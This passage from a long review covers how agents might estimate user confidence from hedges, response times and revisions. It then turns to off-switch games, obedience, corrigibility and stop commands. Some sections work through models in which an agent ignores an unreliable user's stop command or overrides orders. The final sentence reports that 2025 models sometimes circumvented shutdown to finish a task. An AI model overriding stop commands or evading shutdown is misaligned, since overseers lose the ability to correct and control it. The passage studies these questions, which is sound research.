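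CLIPS can't infer c, because Tan and colleagues assume that the person knows their own goal. Their model has a parameter for how efficiently people pursue a goal, but someone who wanders because they can't decide between two gems would look like someone pursuing one of them inefficiently. To infer confidence, a designer would have to add it to the prior and describe how people behave when they are undecided, for example that they may turn back halfway. The language model would also need examples of how people word the same command when they are sure and when they are not. The existing examples pair a plain command to unlock a door with "Can you unlock the door for me?", and didn't need a record of how sure the speaker was. The new examples would need one, ideally based on which requests people later changed.

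Suitable probabilities can also be hard to get. Tan and colleagues used older base models (ones without further training as assistants) because these models' probabilities were more spread out, and many commercial models don't provide probabilities at all. A designer may have to settle for asking a model how sure the user sounds.

### How people and models read hedges

Several groups have measured the probabilities people attach to hedges. In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) gave 94 people sentences such as "Sonia believes it is unlikely it will rain today" and asked how likely the speaker thought the event was, on a scale from 0 to 100 in steps of five. For a given expression, two people gave the same answer only about 18% of the time, and only 28% of people gave the most common answer. But the average answers followed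 a clear order, with "almost certain" above "likely" and "likely" above "possible".

"Possible" has the least settled meaning of the common expressions of uncertainty. According to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, people use and interpret it to mean anything from 17% to 89%. In older studies, readers' estimates clustered near 0% and near 50%, presumably because some readers take the word to mean only that nothing rules the event out.

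A single number does not show this disagreement. In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) represent a hedged statement by a Beta distribution, a curve over values from 0 to 1 with two parameters, α and β. The mean, α/(α + β), is the typical reading, and readers agree more closely when the sum α + β is larger. Beta(14, 6) and Beta(1.4, 0.6) both have a mean of 0.7, but readers cluster around 0.7 in the first case and scatter across most of the range in the second. An agent could store hedges in this form, but Yeh and colleagues built their list of hedges from ratings by language models, so the list may understate how much people differ.

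Language models closely match how people, on average, interpret expressions of uncertainty. Seven of the ten models that Belem and colleagues tested agreed with the crowd better than a typical participant did. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) compared 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, with averages from 20 earlier human studies. The models ranked all eleven expressions in the same order as people did but rated most of them a little higher. The biggest gap was for "possible", at about 51 for the models and 37 for people.

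Model size affects how well this works. Petridis and colleagues also had each model turn a number into a word and, in a separate query, turn the word back into a number. GPT-5.5's final number was on average 4.5 points from the original, while four small models were less accurate than if they had always answered 50. Developers who use a small, cheap model to screen requests for doubt should probably test it first.

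A small model trained to judge confidence from wording can do better than a large general one. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) collected 50,000 human ratings of hedged answers and trained a small model to predict them. Its typical error was about 7 points, compared with 14 for GPT-5. But they had discarded about three quarters of the ratings, mostly because they were too far from the average, so the test measured how well the models matched ratings that people already agreed on.

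Belem and colleagues found a more worrying problem when they switched to statements that readers could recognise as true or false. The models were still asked how sure the speaker was, but the six best gave answers 7 points lower on average when the statement was false, a much larger shift than people showed. An agent with the same bias that thought deleting a table was a mistake would tend to read the user's "probably" as weaker than it was, mistaking its own doubt for the user's. These models were from 2024. Petridis and colleagues showed newer models the expressions without any statement attached, so they did not test for this bias.

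### Hedges in requests

All of these studies concern claims about facts, and their numbers may not apply to requests. A listener can infer something about the likelihood of corruption from "The file is possibly corrupted", but wouldn't infer from "Could you possibly send me the file?" that the speaker is 42% sure of wanting it.

The usual explanation comes from Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson's politeness theory. They proposed that people care about their "face", or public self-image, which includes the wish for others' approval (positive face) and the wish to act without interference (negative face). Requests threaten the listener's negative face, so speakers soften them by apologising, asking indirectly or pretending to doubt that the listener can comply. In the theory, how much speakers soften a request depends on the social distance between the two people, the listener's power over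 the speaker and the size of the imposition, but not on how confident the speaker is in the request.

*A Computational Approach to Politeness with Application to Social Factors* (2013) examined requests from Wikipedia and treated hedges and indirect questions as markers of politeness. People often combine them, as in "Would it be at all possible", and the politeness builds up. Hedges in factual claims combine differently. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compiled average readings for 115 hedges and scores a statement containing several of them by taking the mean, because experiments found that listeners do roughly that. An agent that applied the same rule to requests could mistake the most polite users for the least decided.

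Courtesy also distorts hedges about facts. According to *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, doctors may say that a tumour is "possibly" malignant when they think it probably is, and keep "probably" for when they are quite certain. Patients often, but not always, see through this.

People may be blunter with machines. *How To Do Things With Prompts* (2026) found politeness markers in 16.2% of instructions to chatbots in 2023 and 10.9% in 2025. It attributes the low rate to chatbots having no face to threaten, and the remaining courtesy to habit. If that's right, a hedge to an agent could be better evidence of doubt than the same hedge to a colleague, because it would be less likely to be there for courtesy. However, the paper counted politeness markers in general and did not test whether users who hedged were less sure.

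The likelihood could account for courtesy. *The alignment model of indirect communication* describes a speaker who balances being informative against being kind, with a weight ω between 0 and 1 on being informative. A speaker with a high ω would tell a friend that their cookies are poor, while one with a low ω would say they were "not bad". An agent could estimate P(u | g, c, ω), with a separate ω for each user. When ω is close to 0, the wording is almost no evidence about c, and the agent should stay close to its prior. Estimating ω would take many messages from one person, so the agent couldn't do it for a new user.

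### Who hedges

Until it has that history, an agent has to rely on averages, but hedging differs between groups. Women said "maybe" more often than men in Aijmer's recordings and reported more doubt in Enke and Graeber's experiments. They may say "maybe" more often because they feel more doubt, because they have a different manner of speaking, or both. We can't tell which from these studies, because Aijmer did not measure doubt and Enke and Graeber did not record speech.

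Politeness theory implies that people hedge more when they address someone with power over them. Readers don't seem to correct for this. In *How authority affects social evaluations of negotiation words*, people rated how knowledgeable a speaker seemed after a hedged answer, and the ratings did not differ significantly whether the speaker was a professor, a teaching assistant or a classmate. A model trained to match such ratings would presumably not correct for status either.

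An agent may make the opposite mistake with second-language speakers and overestimate their confidence. *Some linguistic and pragmatic considerations affecting science reporting in English* describes manuscripts by non-native writers as sounding overconfident because the writers have not mastered the English system of hedges. If such a writer is unsure about a deletion, the agent may see only a flat instruction to delete. The numbers attached to hedges may also not apply to speakers of other languages. Belem and colleagues recruited only participants in the United States, and they warn that "probable" and "very likely" may differ in meaning between English and Chinese.

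How much people hedge also depends on their setting and profession. *How Uncertainty Is Talked About in Language Discordant and Concordant Health Consultations* examined conversations in emergency departments, where both patients and staff used more adverbs of uncertainty than of certainty, most often "probably" and "maybe". *Bridging corpus diagnostics and EAP pedagogy* explains that in academic English, people expect scholars to present new findings cautiously, and a claim without hedges can look unscientific. A scientist who tells an agent "we might want to rerun the regression" could therefore be hedging out of professional habit rather than doubt.

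Ignoring these differences would be unfair to some groups. But to correct for them by group, the agent would have to guess a user's sex, rank or first language, and it would still be wrong about many individuals.

### The time people take to decide

Response times seem to offer a way round this problem, because people don't usually pause out of politeness. Psychologists commonly explain response times with the drift-diffusion model, in which a person comparing two options gathers evidence over time, moving a running total up or down. The total drifts towards the option they prefer at an average rate v, with a lot of random variation. They choose one option when the total reaches +a and the other when it reaches −a.

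The rate v is the strength of the preference. The distance a is the person's caution, or how much evidence they require before they commit. The model then gives two formulas:

chance of choosing the preferred option = 1 / (1 + exp(−2av))

mean decision time = (a / v) × tanh(av)

The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as its input grows. The unit of time is arbitrary.

| | Caution, a | Strength, v | Chance of choosing the preferred option | Mean decision time |
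|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual person, weak view | 1 | 0.2 | 60% | 0.99 |
| Casual person, firm view | 1 | 2 | 98% | 0.48 |
| Careful person, firm view | 2 | 2 | over 99.9% | 1.00 |

If a person's caution stays the same, the time they take to decide indicates how confident they are. The casual person takes twice as long when their view is weak as when it is firm. But the careful person with a firm view is just as slow as the casual person with a weak one, so an agent that measured only time could not tell them apart, even though the casual person would choose differently four times in ten and the careful person almost never would.

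Caution probably also varies within one person. Most users would take more care over deleting a payments table than over renaming a log file, so they would answer more slowly when the agent most needs to know how sure they are. In the model, extra care makes a choice slower and more reliable. An agent that treated every slow answer as a sign of doubt would mistake these more reliable answers for less reliable ones.

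Repeated observations can solve this. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses the fact that if one option counts as +1 and the other as −1, the average choice divided by the average decision time equals v/a. This ratio is 0.2 for the casual person with a weak view and 1 for the careful person with a firm one. But an agent needs many choices to calculate these averages, and a user asks only once for the payments table to be removed.

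The agent also has to know when the person began deciding. The formulas leave out the time spent reading the question, and *Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) notes that this time may depend on the text when the options are passages of writing. A user who replies to an agent after 40 minutes was most likely away for much of that time.

### What response times have added so far

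Researchers have mostly used response times for the related task of training a model to predict which of two options people will prefer. Such training normally uses only people's choices, which carry little information when people nearly always choose the same thing. Li and colleagues give the example of an online shop whose customers skip almost every product. The skips look identical, but a customer who skips a product instantly probably dislikes it more than one who hesitates. In simulations based on three real datasets, adding response times let their system find the best option with fewer errors. The gain came from strong preferences, and response times added little for weak ones.

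Other papers also report benefits from using response times. Sawarni and colleagues tested their method on tasks that included preferences between images, and found that using response times beat using choices alone. According to *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026), a model that learns from examples in its prompt cannot always adapt to a new kind of person from choices alone, but can if it also has their response times. In *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) studied data pooled from anonymous people with differing preferences. Choices alone gave the wrong average preference however much data there was. Adding response times corrected the error in both synthetic data and a real dataset of choices between sooner and later payments.

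These successes depend on holding caution constant. Sawarni and colleagues fix a at 1 in their main analysis, *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* fixes it at ½, and Echenique and colleagues assume that everyone has the same unknown value. Li and colleagues also treat it as unknown, but assume it stays the same across all of a person's choices. An agent's users would break these assumptions whenever they took more care over one request than another.

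*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) requires fewer assumptions because it uses only the order of response times, without converting seconds into strength of preference. It ranks comparisons from fastest to slowest within a group where times are likely to be comparable, such as all the answers from one person, and trains a model to assign bigger differences in value to the faster ones. With simulated response times, this matched the standard method using 61% to 83% as much data.

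On real data, response time performed poorly as a signal of how strong a preference was. Kaufmann and colleagues compared it with two other signals using MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared answers from language models, and tested the trained models on a separate benchmark. The workers' own labels, which marked each preference as slight or clear, improved accuracy by 0.6 percentage points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.41). Agreement among the four people who judged each pair improved it by 3.0 points.

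The workers were also filling in reasons and ratings while being timed, which may have hidden any signal in their response times. Simpler tasks might give better results, but Echenique and colleagues note that the standard datasets for training language models don't record response times. Most agents can't use the signal that did work, because a request to delete a table usually comes from one person rather than a panel of four. Lee and Coricelli's snack experiments also give little reason to expect timing to work for a single user, since the link between speed and certainty was weak and even changed direction.

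### Changes of mind and direct questions

A reversal is much better evidence of a weak preference than a pause is. If the casual person with a weak view and the careful person with a firm one each answered the same question twice, independently, the formula for choice implies that the casual person's answers would differ 48% of the time and the careful person's less than once in a thousand. So if a user says on Monday to remove a table and on Tuesday to keep it, the agent can be fairly sure that the preference is weak. Consistency is much weaker evidence of a firm preference, because even the person with a weak view would give the same answer twice 52% of the time. In practice it is weaker still, because people remember what they said, so their answers aren't independent.

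Users sometimes revise an instruction for reasons other than doubt. A user who writes "no, put it back" may have wanted a different table deleted, in which case the agent should correct its estimate of the goal and leave its estimate of the user's confidence roughly unchanged. The user's deadline may also have moved, or a colleague may have overruled them. An agent that treated every correction as a sign of indecision would rate users as more indecisive the more often it misunderstood them.

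What users do around a request also matters. If someone suggests dropping a table that they queried an hour earlier, the agent has a reason to wonder whether they have thought it through. Tan and colleagues warn that a robot that treats its own actions as evidence may infer, from the fact that it hasn't moved so far, that the person doesn't need its help. CLIPS avoids this by updating only on what the person does. Similarly, an agent that has renamed a table shouldn't treat the new name as a sign that the user wanted the table gone. If the user says nothing about the new name, they may not have noticed it.

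The agent could also ask, "How sure are you?" This takes little effort and treats the user as the authority on their own mind. The answer is somewhat informative, since people's stated confidence is modestly linked to the stability of their choices, but the slight and clear labels in MultiPref suggest that it may not be very informative. Kaufmann and colleagues suspect that self-reports are noisy, and they also had few usable pairs because one label was much more common than the other. People generally prefer to express uncertainty in words, so an agent that asks for a percentage may well get another hedge to interpret, such as "pretty sure".

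Asking what would change the user's mind, such as "Is there anything that would make you want to keep it?", might be more useful because it directly tests whether the request is tentative. If the user answers "only if finance still needs the refunds", the agent knows what to check. A "no" is some evidence that the request is firm.

### Scoring an estimate

Developers need to test an agent's estimates, whatever signals it uses. Since a firm request is one the user will stand by, the agent can record the probability that they will, and someone can check after a fixed period whether they did. A common measure of error is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the user stood by the request and 0 if they revised it. Lower scores are better.

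In the earlier example, 80 of 100 requests to delete a table were firm. An agent that ignored the wording and always answered 0.8 would be perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.16. An agent that took account of the word "maybe" would answer 0.53 for the 30 requests containing it and 0.91 for the other 70. It would also be calibrated, but would have a better score of 0.13. Calibration alone isn't enough, because an agent can be calibrated without distinguishing between requests. For this reason, Tao and colleagues, who score confidence in factual answers, also measure discrimination, which is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. The same measure would work with firm and tentative requests.

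Yeh and colleagues' score also penalises a wrong estimate more heavily when the distribution behind it is narrow. That would suit agents, which should hold a broad distribution for a user they have just met.

Measuring the outcomes is harder than calculating the score. Once the agent has destroyed a table, the user can't change their mind about it. Some users will keep a result they would otherwise have rejected, because they never looked at it or came to like it once it was there. The agent's estimates can also affect the outcomes. If it delays requests it considers tentative, users get more time to reconsider them, and its estimates will look more accurate than they were.

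None of the studies of hedges and response times described here scores its estimates in this way. Belem, Petridis and Tao compare readings of a hedge with other people's readings, while Li, Sawarni and Kaufmann test whether a model predicts choices or recovers preferences. The closest tests are experiments on self-knowledge such as Enke and Graeber's, which compared people's stated doubt with how much their answers later changed. Developers could do something similar by picking a random sample of reversible requests and asking the users a week later whether they would still make them. The sample has to be random because following up only the requests where the agent judged the user unsure would not show how often it wrongly judged users to be confident.

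## When a doubtful person should still be deferred to

Once an agent has estimated how sure its user is, it has to decide how much weight to give the user's decision. It defers when it lets that decision settle the matter even though it could act on its own judgement. In the standard models, a user's doubt can be a reason to defer less or to defer more, depending on what the agent can infer from the doubt.

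### A game with a shared payoff

Most of the theory concerns assistance games, which Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, define formally. The human and the machine take turns to act, and after each round both receive the same reward:

R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

The reward depends on the state of the world (s), the human's action (a_H), the machine's action (a_R) and the human's goal (θ). The human knows θ. The machine starts with a probability for each possible goal and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule as it watches the human act. Both try to maximise the expected total of present and future rewards. The machine has no aims that conflict with the human's, but it can be wrong about what the human wants. The assumption that people know their own goal fits doubtful users poorly, and some later models drop it.

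Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, reduced this to a single decision. The machine is considering an action worth U to the human, where U is negative if the action would do harm. The machine is unsure of U and has three options:

- It can act immediately, for a payoff of U.
- It can switch itself off, for a payoff of 0.
- It can propose the action and wait. The human then either allows it, for a payoff of U, or switches the machine off, for a payoff of 0.

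Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) point out in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* that the game describes any situation where an agent can hand a decision to a person, so the off switch can stand for any veto. An agent that asks "Shall I archive payments_2019?" is taking the game's third option, which is to let the person decide.

Let π(U) be the probability that the human allows an action worth U. The machine's incentive to defer is then

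Δ = E[π(U)U] − max(E[U], 0)

where E is an average over the machine's beliefs about U. E[π(U)U] is the value of proposing the action, and max(E[U], 0) is the value of the better of the other two options. A machine that maximises expected payoff defers when Δ is positive.

### Why a machine would accept a veto

A perfectly rational human allows an action if its value to them, U, is at least 0 and stops it otherwise. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the machine's incentive to defer to such a human, Δ, is never negative, because the human vetoes only harmful actions. Δ is positive whenever the machine thinks U could be positive or negative.

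*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) illustrates the value of asking first with an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. An assistant called Rob could book Alice an expensive hotel, and believes its value to her is equally likely to be anywhere from −40 to 60. Booking it outright has an expected value of 10. Asking first has an expected value of 18, because there is a 60% chance that Alice approves, and the booking is worth 30 on average if she does. Even if Rob is 90% sure that she would like the hotel, with values from −10 to 90, asking is still worth slightly more than booking (40.5 versus 40).

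The second margin is very thin, and Neth shows that it depends on Rob learning Alice's preference without error. Suppose Rob sometimes hears "yes" as "no" or the reverse. With these numbers, an error rate above about 1.2% makes booking outright the better option. A confident machine therefore gains from asking only if the human, or at least the channel between them, is nearly free of error.

In the extreme case, the machine is certain of U, the action's value. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that it then loses nothing by deferring to a perfectly rational human, but that if the human might decide wrongly, deferring is worse than acting on its own. For example, if the machine is certain that an action is worth 10 and the human would allow it 98% of the time, proposing it is worth only 9.8 on average.

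Neth also questions whether real machines would value information as the theorem requires. A machine that gives extra weight to the worst case, or that doubts it will update its beliefs correctly, can rationally prefer not to learn something. Neth notes, but sets aside, the theorem's assumption that asking doesn't change what the human wants. The experiments on preference construction give some reason to doubt that assumption, since the prices participants gave shifted towards whatever number the experimenters had asked about.

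### People who make mistakes

Some people's decisions are too unreliable to defer to at all. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car whose only passenger is a toddler on the way to preschool, who should not have an off switch within reach. To cover less extreme cases, they model a noisily rational human, who chooses the better option more often the more is at stake:

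π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

The parameter β measures how error-prone the person is. When β is close to 0, they almost always choose correctly, and when it is very large, they choose almost at random.

If the machine's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the incentive to defer becomes

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(correction)

Here π′(U) is how steeply the chance of approval rises as the action gets better, so it measures how well the human's decision tracks their interests. P(correction) is the chance that the human overrules the machine's best guess. The second term is the value that would be lost if those corrections were random. Deferring is better when the machine is uncertain enough, and the human's decision tracks their interests well enough, to outweigh that loss.

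A simpler case shows how this works, using invented numbers. Suppose an agent is thinking of archiving the old payments table. Archiving is worth +10 to the user with probability p and −10 otherwise. If the agent proposes it, the user judges correctly with probability q. The expected values are:

- acting: 10p − 10(1 − p) = 10(2p − 1)
- deferring: 10pq − 10(1 − p)(1 − q) = 10(p + q − 1)

The difference between them is 10(q − p). So if p is at least one half, the agent should defer only if q is greater than p, meaning the user is more likely to judge the proposal correctly than the agent is to be right if it acts. If p is below one half, the agent's alternative is to leave the table alone, and it should defer only if q is greater than 1 − p.

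For a noisily rational user, q falls as β rises. With a payoff of 10 either way, q is 0.73 when β is 10 and 0.55 when β is 50.

| Agent's belief, p | User's accuracy, q | Act | Do nothing | Defer | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.73 | 2 | 0 | 3.3 | Defer |
| 0.6 | 0.55 | 2 | 0 | 1.5 | Act |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | Defer |
| 0.4 | 0.55 | −2 | 0 | −0.5 | Do nothing |

When p is 0.6, the agent stops deferring once β passes about 25. It then archives the table without asking, although it is only 60% sure that this is what the user needs.

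### Doubt about the user and doubt about the action

The second and third rows of the table differ only in the agent's own confidence, which falls from 0.6 to 0.5. The user is equally unreliable in both, but the agent should act in the second row and defer in the third.

A user's doubt can change either p, the agent's estimate of the chance that its action is right, or q, its estimate of how reliably the user can judge that. If the agent takes "I'm not really sure" to mean that the user is a poor judge of the question, it lowers q and has less reason to defer. If it takes the same words as a sign that the action may be a mistake, it moves p towards one half and has more reason to defer. An agent that responded to doubt only by lowering q would take over decisions from the users who had warned it that something might be wrong.

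What the user is unsure about helps show whether the agent should trust the user's judgement less or become less sure itself. Someone who says "drop it, I think, I've been up all night" is giving a reason to trust their judgement less. Someone who says "drop it, I think, though finance may still need the refunds" has told the agent something about the table, so the agent should become less sure about dropping it. This user may still be an excellent judge once they know what finance needs.

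Often both numbers should fall, because the agent's confidence in the action came from the request. Suppose the agent had no view about the table until the user asked to archive it, and that this user's requests are right with probability r. After the request, p equals r. If the agent then asks "Are you sure?" and the user judges afresh with the same accuracy, q also equals r. Acting and deferring then have the same value, however doubtful the user is, so a plain request for confirmation gains nothing, even if it takes no time or effort.

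Further information breaks the tie. If the agent finds that nothing reads from the table, p rises above q and the agent should act. If it finds a monthly report that might use the table, p falls and the agent should defer, unless the evidence is strong enough to abandon the action altogether. If the agent can show the user that report, q rises and deferring becomes more valuable.

The original game leaves out such differences in knowledge. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) note in *Will an AI with Private Information Allow Itself to Be Switched Off?* that earlier theory assumed humans know everything the machine knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2025), by the same group, reports that sharing information never leaves the pair worse off, but that limited communication can make the machine defer less. Presumably, one useful fact from the user sometimes leaves the agent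 better placed than the user to decide. Deference is therefore a poor measure of how well an agent serves a user.

Hesitation may also mean that little is at stake. In the formula for noisy rationality, a user's accuracy depends only on the ratio U/β. A user with a β of 10 choosing between options worth +2 and −2 is right 55% of the time, and so is a user with a β of 50 choosing between options worth +10 and −10. An agent that saw only the hesitation could not tell these users apart. But if p was 0.6 and the agent made the wrong choice between acting and deferring, it would lose 0.1 in the low-stakes case and 0.5 in the high-stakes case.

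An agent should rarely change q much because a person hedges. In the lottery and snack experiments, people's stated doubt only modestly predicted whether they would change their choices, and the experiments didn't measure whether those choices were good. The agent also can't protect itself by assuming that it knows very little. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated customers who gave noisy reports of what they wanted, and the machine created the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence. A more uncertain machine deferred more readily but was less useful, and it lost more value when it had more actions to choose from.

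### What an agent gains by departing from orders

The off-switch game has one decision and no history. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied a machine that receives a series of orders and can learn from them. At each step the human orders an action, and the machine decides whether to carry it out or do something else. The value of an action is a weighted sum of its features, and the human knows the weights. If the action changes a database, the features might be storage saved, records kept and programs broken.

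Milli and colleagues define a machine's autonomy advantage as the extra reward it earns compared with always following orders. They proved that a machine with a correct model of the human earns at least as much on average as one that always obeys, and that strict obedience is optimal only if the human is perfectly rational. For example, past orders may show that a user cares a lot about refund records. If that user then orders a deletion that would destroy some of them, the order might be a mistake. The machine can compare it with everything else the user has asked for, while an obedient machine acts on the latest order alone.

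More error-prone people have more to gain in the long run from a machine that learns what they want from their orders. But their orders are noisier evidence, so the machine takes longer to learn. In simulations with 10 possible actions and 10 features, the advantage started lower and ended higher for less rational humans than for more rational ones. This suggests that an agent should defer to an unsure user at first, when it has the least evidence of that user's real preferences.

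These gains depend on the machine having the right model of the person. If the model includes irrelevant features, the machine obeys more than it should but still does better than a strictly obedient one. If the model lacks features the person cares about, the machine obeys too little and can do worse than if it had followed orders. Suppose an agent has no concept of an audit. A user who keeps ordering it to retain old tables for the auditors will look erratic, and the agent will start to overrule orders that were right.

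Milli and colleagues suggest a way to check whether a machine's model of human preferences is missing features. The machine can estimate those preferences by maximum likelihood, choosing the weights that make past orders most probable. If the model contains the right features, the estimate from the first order should nearly always support following that order. So the machine obeys every order for an initial period and records how often an estimate from that order alone would have led it to obey. If the rate is well below 100%, features are probably missing, and the machine keeps obeying. In the simulations, a trial period of ten orders improved results when features were missing and did not worsen later results when they weren't.

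Another advantage of maximum likelihood is that a machine using it takes the same actions even if it is wrong about β, the human's error rate. The probability of an order depends only on the weights divided by β, so a wrong β scales all the weights by the same factor and doesn't change which action comes out best. The theoretically optimal machine can act differently if β is wrong, because it balances the orders against its prior beliefs, and β determines how much the orders count.

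This seems to favour agents that don't try to estimate how reliable their users are, but the proof assumes that β is the same for every order. The result therefore covers only an agent that misjudges how careful a user is in general. If a user is sure of some requests and tentative about others, misjudging which are which, for example by mistaking a polite instruction for a doubtful one, changes how much each request counts and can change the action the agent chooses.

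Milli and colleagues conclude that machines should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but should "err on the side of obedience" until their models are better. Their experiments used simulated humans who made noisily rational errors, but real people also make systematic ones. Someone whose choice depends on how a question is framed, for example, will be consistently wrong in one direction, and more orders of the same kind won't correct that.

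### Doubt between options that a person cannot rank

A user may also hesitate because they have two aims and no settled way to weigh one against the other. Two 2025 papers by Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* and the longer *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, examine how such a person appears to a machine.

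In a signalling game, one player has private information and sends a message, and the other acts on it. Here the human's message is a list of choices between pairs of options. The machine learns the human's preferences from the list, then acts, does nothing or defers. The earlier results still hold when there is a single scale of value. The machine never has a reason to avoid supervision by a rational human, and it defers to an error-prone one only if it is uncertain about what they want. In 1,000 simulations, each with 30 noisy choices, a machine that kept only its best estimate of the human's preferences never deferred. Three versions that also tracked their uncertainty sometimes deferred, and they made broadly similar decisions despite using different approximations.

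Suppose a user cares about a tidy database and keeping payment history. Deleting the table is better by 3 on tidiness and worse by 3 on history. If a form makes the user choose, they have to weigh the two goals somehow. With a weight of 0.6 on tidiness and the rest on history, deleting wins by 0.6. With a weight of 0.4 on tidiness, it loses by 0.6. The user's answer can therefore change from day to day if the weight drifts.

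Benavoli and colleagues proved that a machine that assumes a single scale will estimate that this user is error-prone, even if they never make a mistake on either aim. The apparent error rate is highest where the aims conflict most. A machine that is also certain of its estimate will stop deferring. In the earlier example, this means the machine has set q near one half because it made the user answer a question with no right answer.

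The longer paper's remedy is to let people say that neither option is better. The machine then learns a separate scale for each aim and treats one option as better only if it scores higher on every scale. Under this rule, deferring to a rational human is again never worse than the alternatives. However, the machine does nothing when neither option scores higher on every scale, so the user still has to resolve the conflict or ask for help with it.

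The drifting weights are an assumption about how people handle forced choices, which the researchers did not test on people. It fits reasonably well with Slovic's account of preference reversals, in which the form of a question changes how much weight people give to each feature. It also suggests that an agent asking "Delete or keep?" could offer "I can't decide between them" as an answer, and should not count that answer against the user's judgement. Benavoli and colleagues point out that most of the preference data used to train language models lacks this option.

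### Users who cannot correct a machine

An agent willing to defer might still misread the user so badly that nothing the user does can correct the mistake. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac found a small example of this in a game where a human and a robot build a shape from blocks.

Two blocks are already stacked and two remain. The human will place one and the robot the other. The human wants either shape A, which needs both blocks at the side, or shape B, which needs one at the side and one on top. A typical goal-inferring robot assumes that the human acts as if working alone. Someone building A would have to place a block at the side, while someone building B could start with either position, so a side block is only mild evidence for A. If the robot's initial probability for A is b, its new one is at most

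2b / (1 + b)

If b is 0.2, this is only 0.33, so the robot still expects B. It puts its block on top, which completes B. If the human starts on top instead, the robot puts its block at the side, which also completes B. Whenever b is below one third, a human who wants A can't get it, wherever they start.

A different robot avoids the trap by assuming that the human chooses each move partly to inform the robot. Someone who wanted B could make that clear by starting on top, without losing anything. The robot therefore takes a side block to mean A and becomes certain of A after one move, whatever it believed before. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac proved that a single round of this reasoning is optimal in any game where each goal has its own signal and the human loses nothing by sending it. They call the resulting robot corrigible, meaning that people can correct it.

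The proof assumes that the human knows the goal and is close to perfectly rational. If a user put a block at the side while still thinking it over, the robot would commit to A just as firmly as if the user had decided. The reasoning that lets a decided user correct an agent in one move also makes the agent infer too much from an undecided user's moves. An agent could reduce this error by assuming the human is less rational, which would make it less certain after each move.

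Users of language-based agents can correct a mistake more easily, by typing "No, the other one." The block-building result matters more when an agent infers goals from what a user clicks, edits or leaves alone. It also shows that an agent can't count on later corrections to fix a strong initial assumption unless it checks that the user has a way to make them.

### The command to stop

One possible safeguard is to let a user's doubt make an agent less ready to act, but never less ready to obey a command to stop. The agent would hesitate if a user said "maybe archive it", but it would stop if the same user said "actually, maybe stop".

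The basic off-switch game does not support this rule. If the unreliable user from earlier, with p at 0.6 and q at 0.55, tells the agent to stop, the chance that archiving is good falls only to 0.55 by Bayes' rule. Archiving still has a positive expected value, so the agent should ignore the command. Always obeying would reduce the average value per proposal from 2 to 1.5. Hesitating over this user's tentative requests can cause the same loss, because acting without asking has the higher expected value in this model.

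But the game treats every stop as final, so a mistaken stop loses the user the whole benefit of the action. In most software work the user can restart the agent, so a mistaken stop only delays the work. Suppose the delay is a loss of 1 and wrongly continuing is still a loss of 10. With the same unreliable user, the agent should obey unless it was more than 92% sure of the action beforehand, compared with 55% when stopping was final.

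Stop commands may also be more informative than the user's general level of doubt suggests. Wängberg and colleagues let the human's reliability differ between good and bad actions. Write q₊ for the chance that the human allows a good action and q₋ for the chance that they stop a bad one. If a good action gains G and a bad one loses L, deferring is better than acting when

(1 − p) × q₋ × L > p × (1 − q₊) × G

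The left side is the expected harm that the human's stops prevent, and the right side is the expected benefit lost to mistaken stops. A distracted user might interrupt only 30% of bad actions, but also only 5% of good ones. This user is a poor supervisor because they miss most mistakes. Yet if p was 0.6, an interruption from them lowers the chance that the action is good to 20%. An agent that discounted the interruption because the user seemed vague would discard its best evidence.

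These arguments support a strong presumption in favour of stopping, but not an absolute rule. Under a presumption, an agent that is 99% sure would still override the user. The case for an absolute rule is that the agent may be wrong to be so sure. Milli and colleagues showed that a machine whose model is missing features gives the human's orders too little weight. It would use the same faulty model to decide whether a stop command counted.

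In their longer paper, Benavoli and colleagues give the absolute rule a mathematical form. They first consider giving the agent a bonus, γ, for obeying a stop command. The bonus would have to exceed anything the agent could gain by continuing, and those gains grow with the number of tasks. An infinite bonus wouldn't work either, because every obedient option would have the same infinite value and the agent couldn't choose between them. Instead, they have the agent first compare whether each option complies with the command, and consider the value of the task only to break ties. No amount of task value can then outweigh a stop command, and the agent remains useful when nobody has told it to stop.

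In this model, the human's errors affect the task but never the stop command. Benavoli and colleagues justify this by saying that stopping is simple enough for an error-prone person to understand. That is plausible, but it is an assumption, and the safeguard depends on this difference between the task and the stop command. They also don't say how to build such a ranking into a trained model, and they cite tests in which models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes circumvented a shutdown to finish a task.

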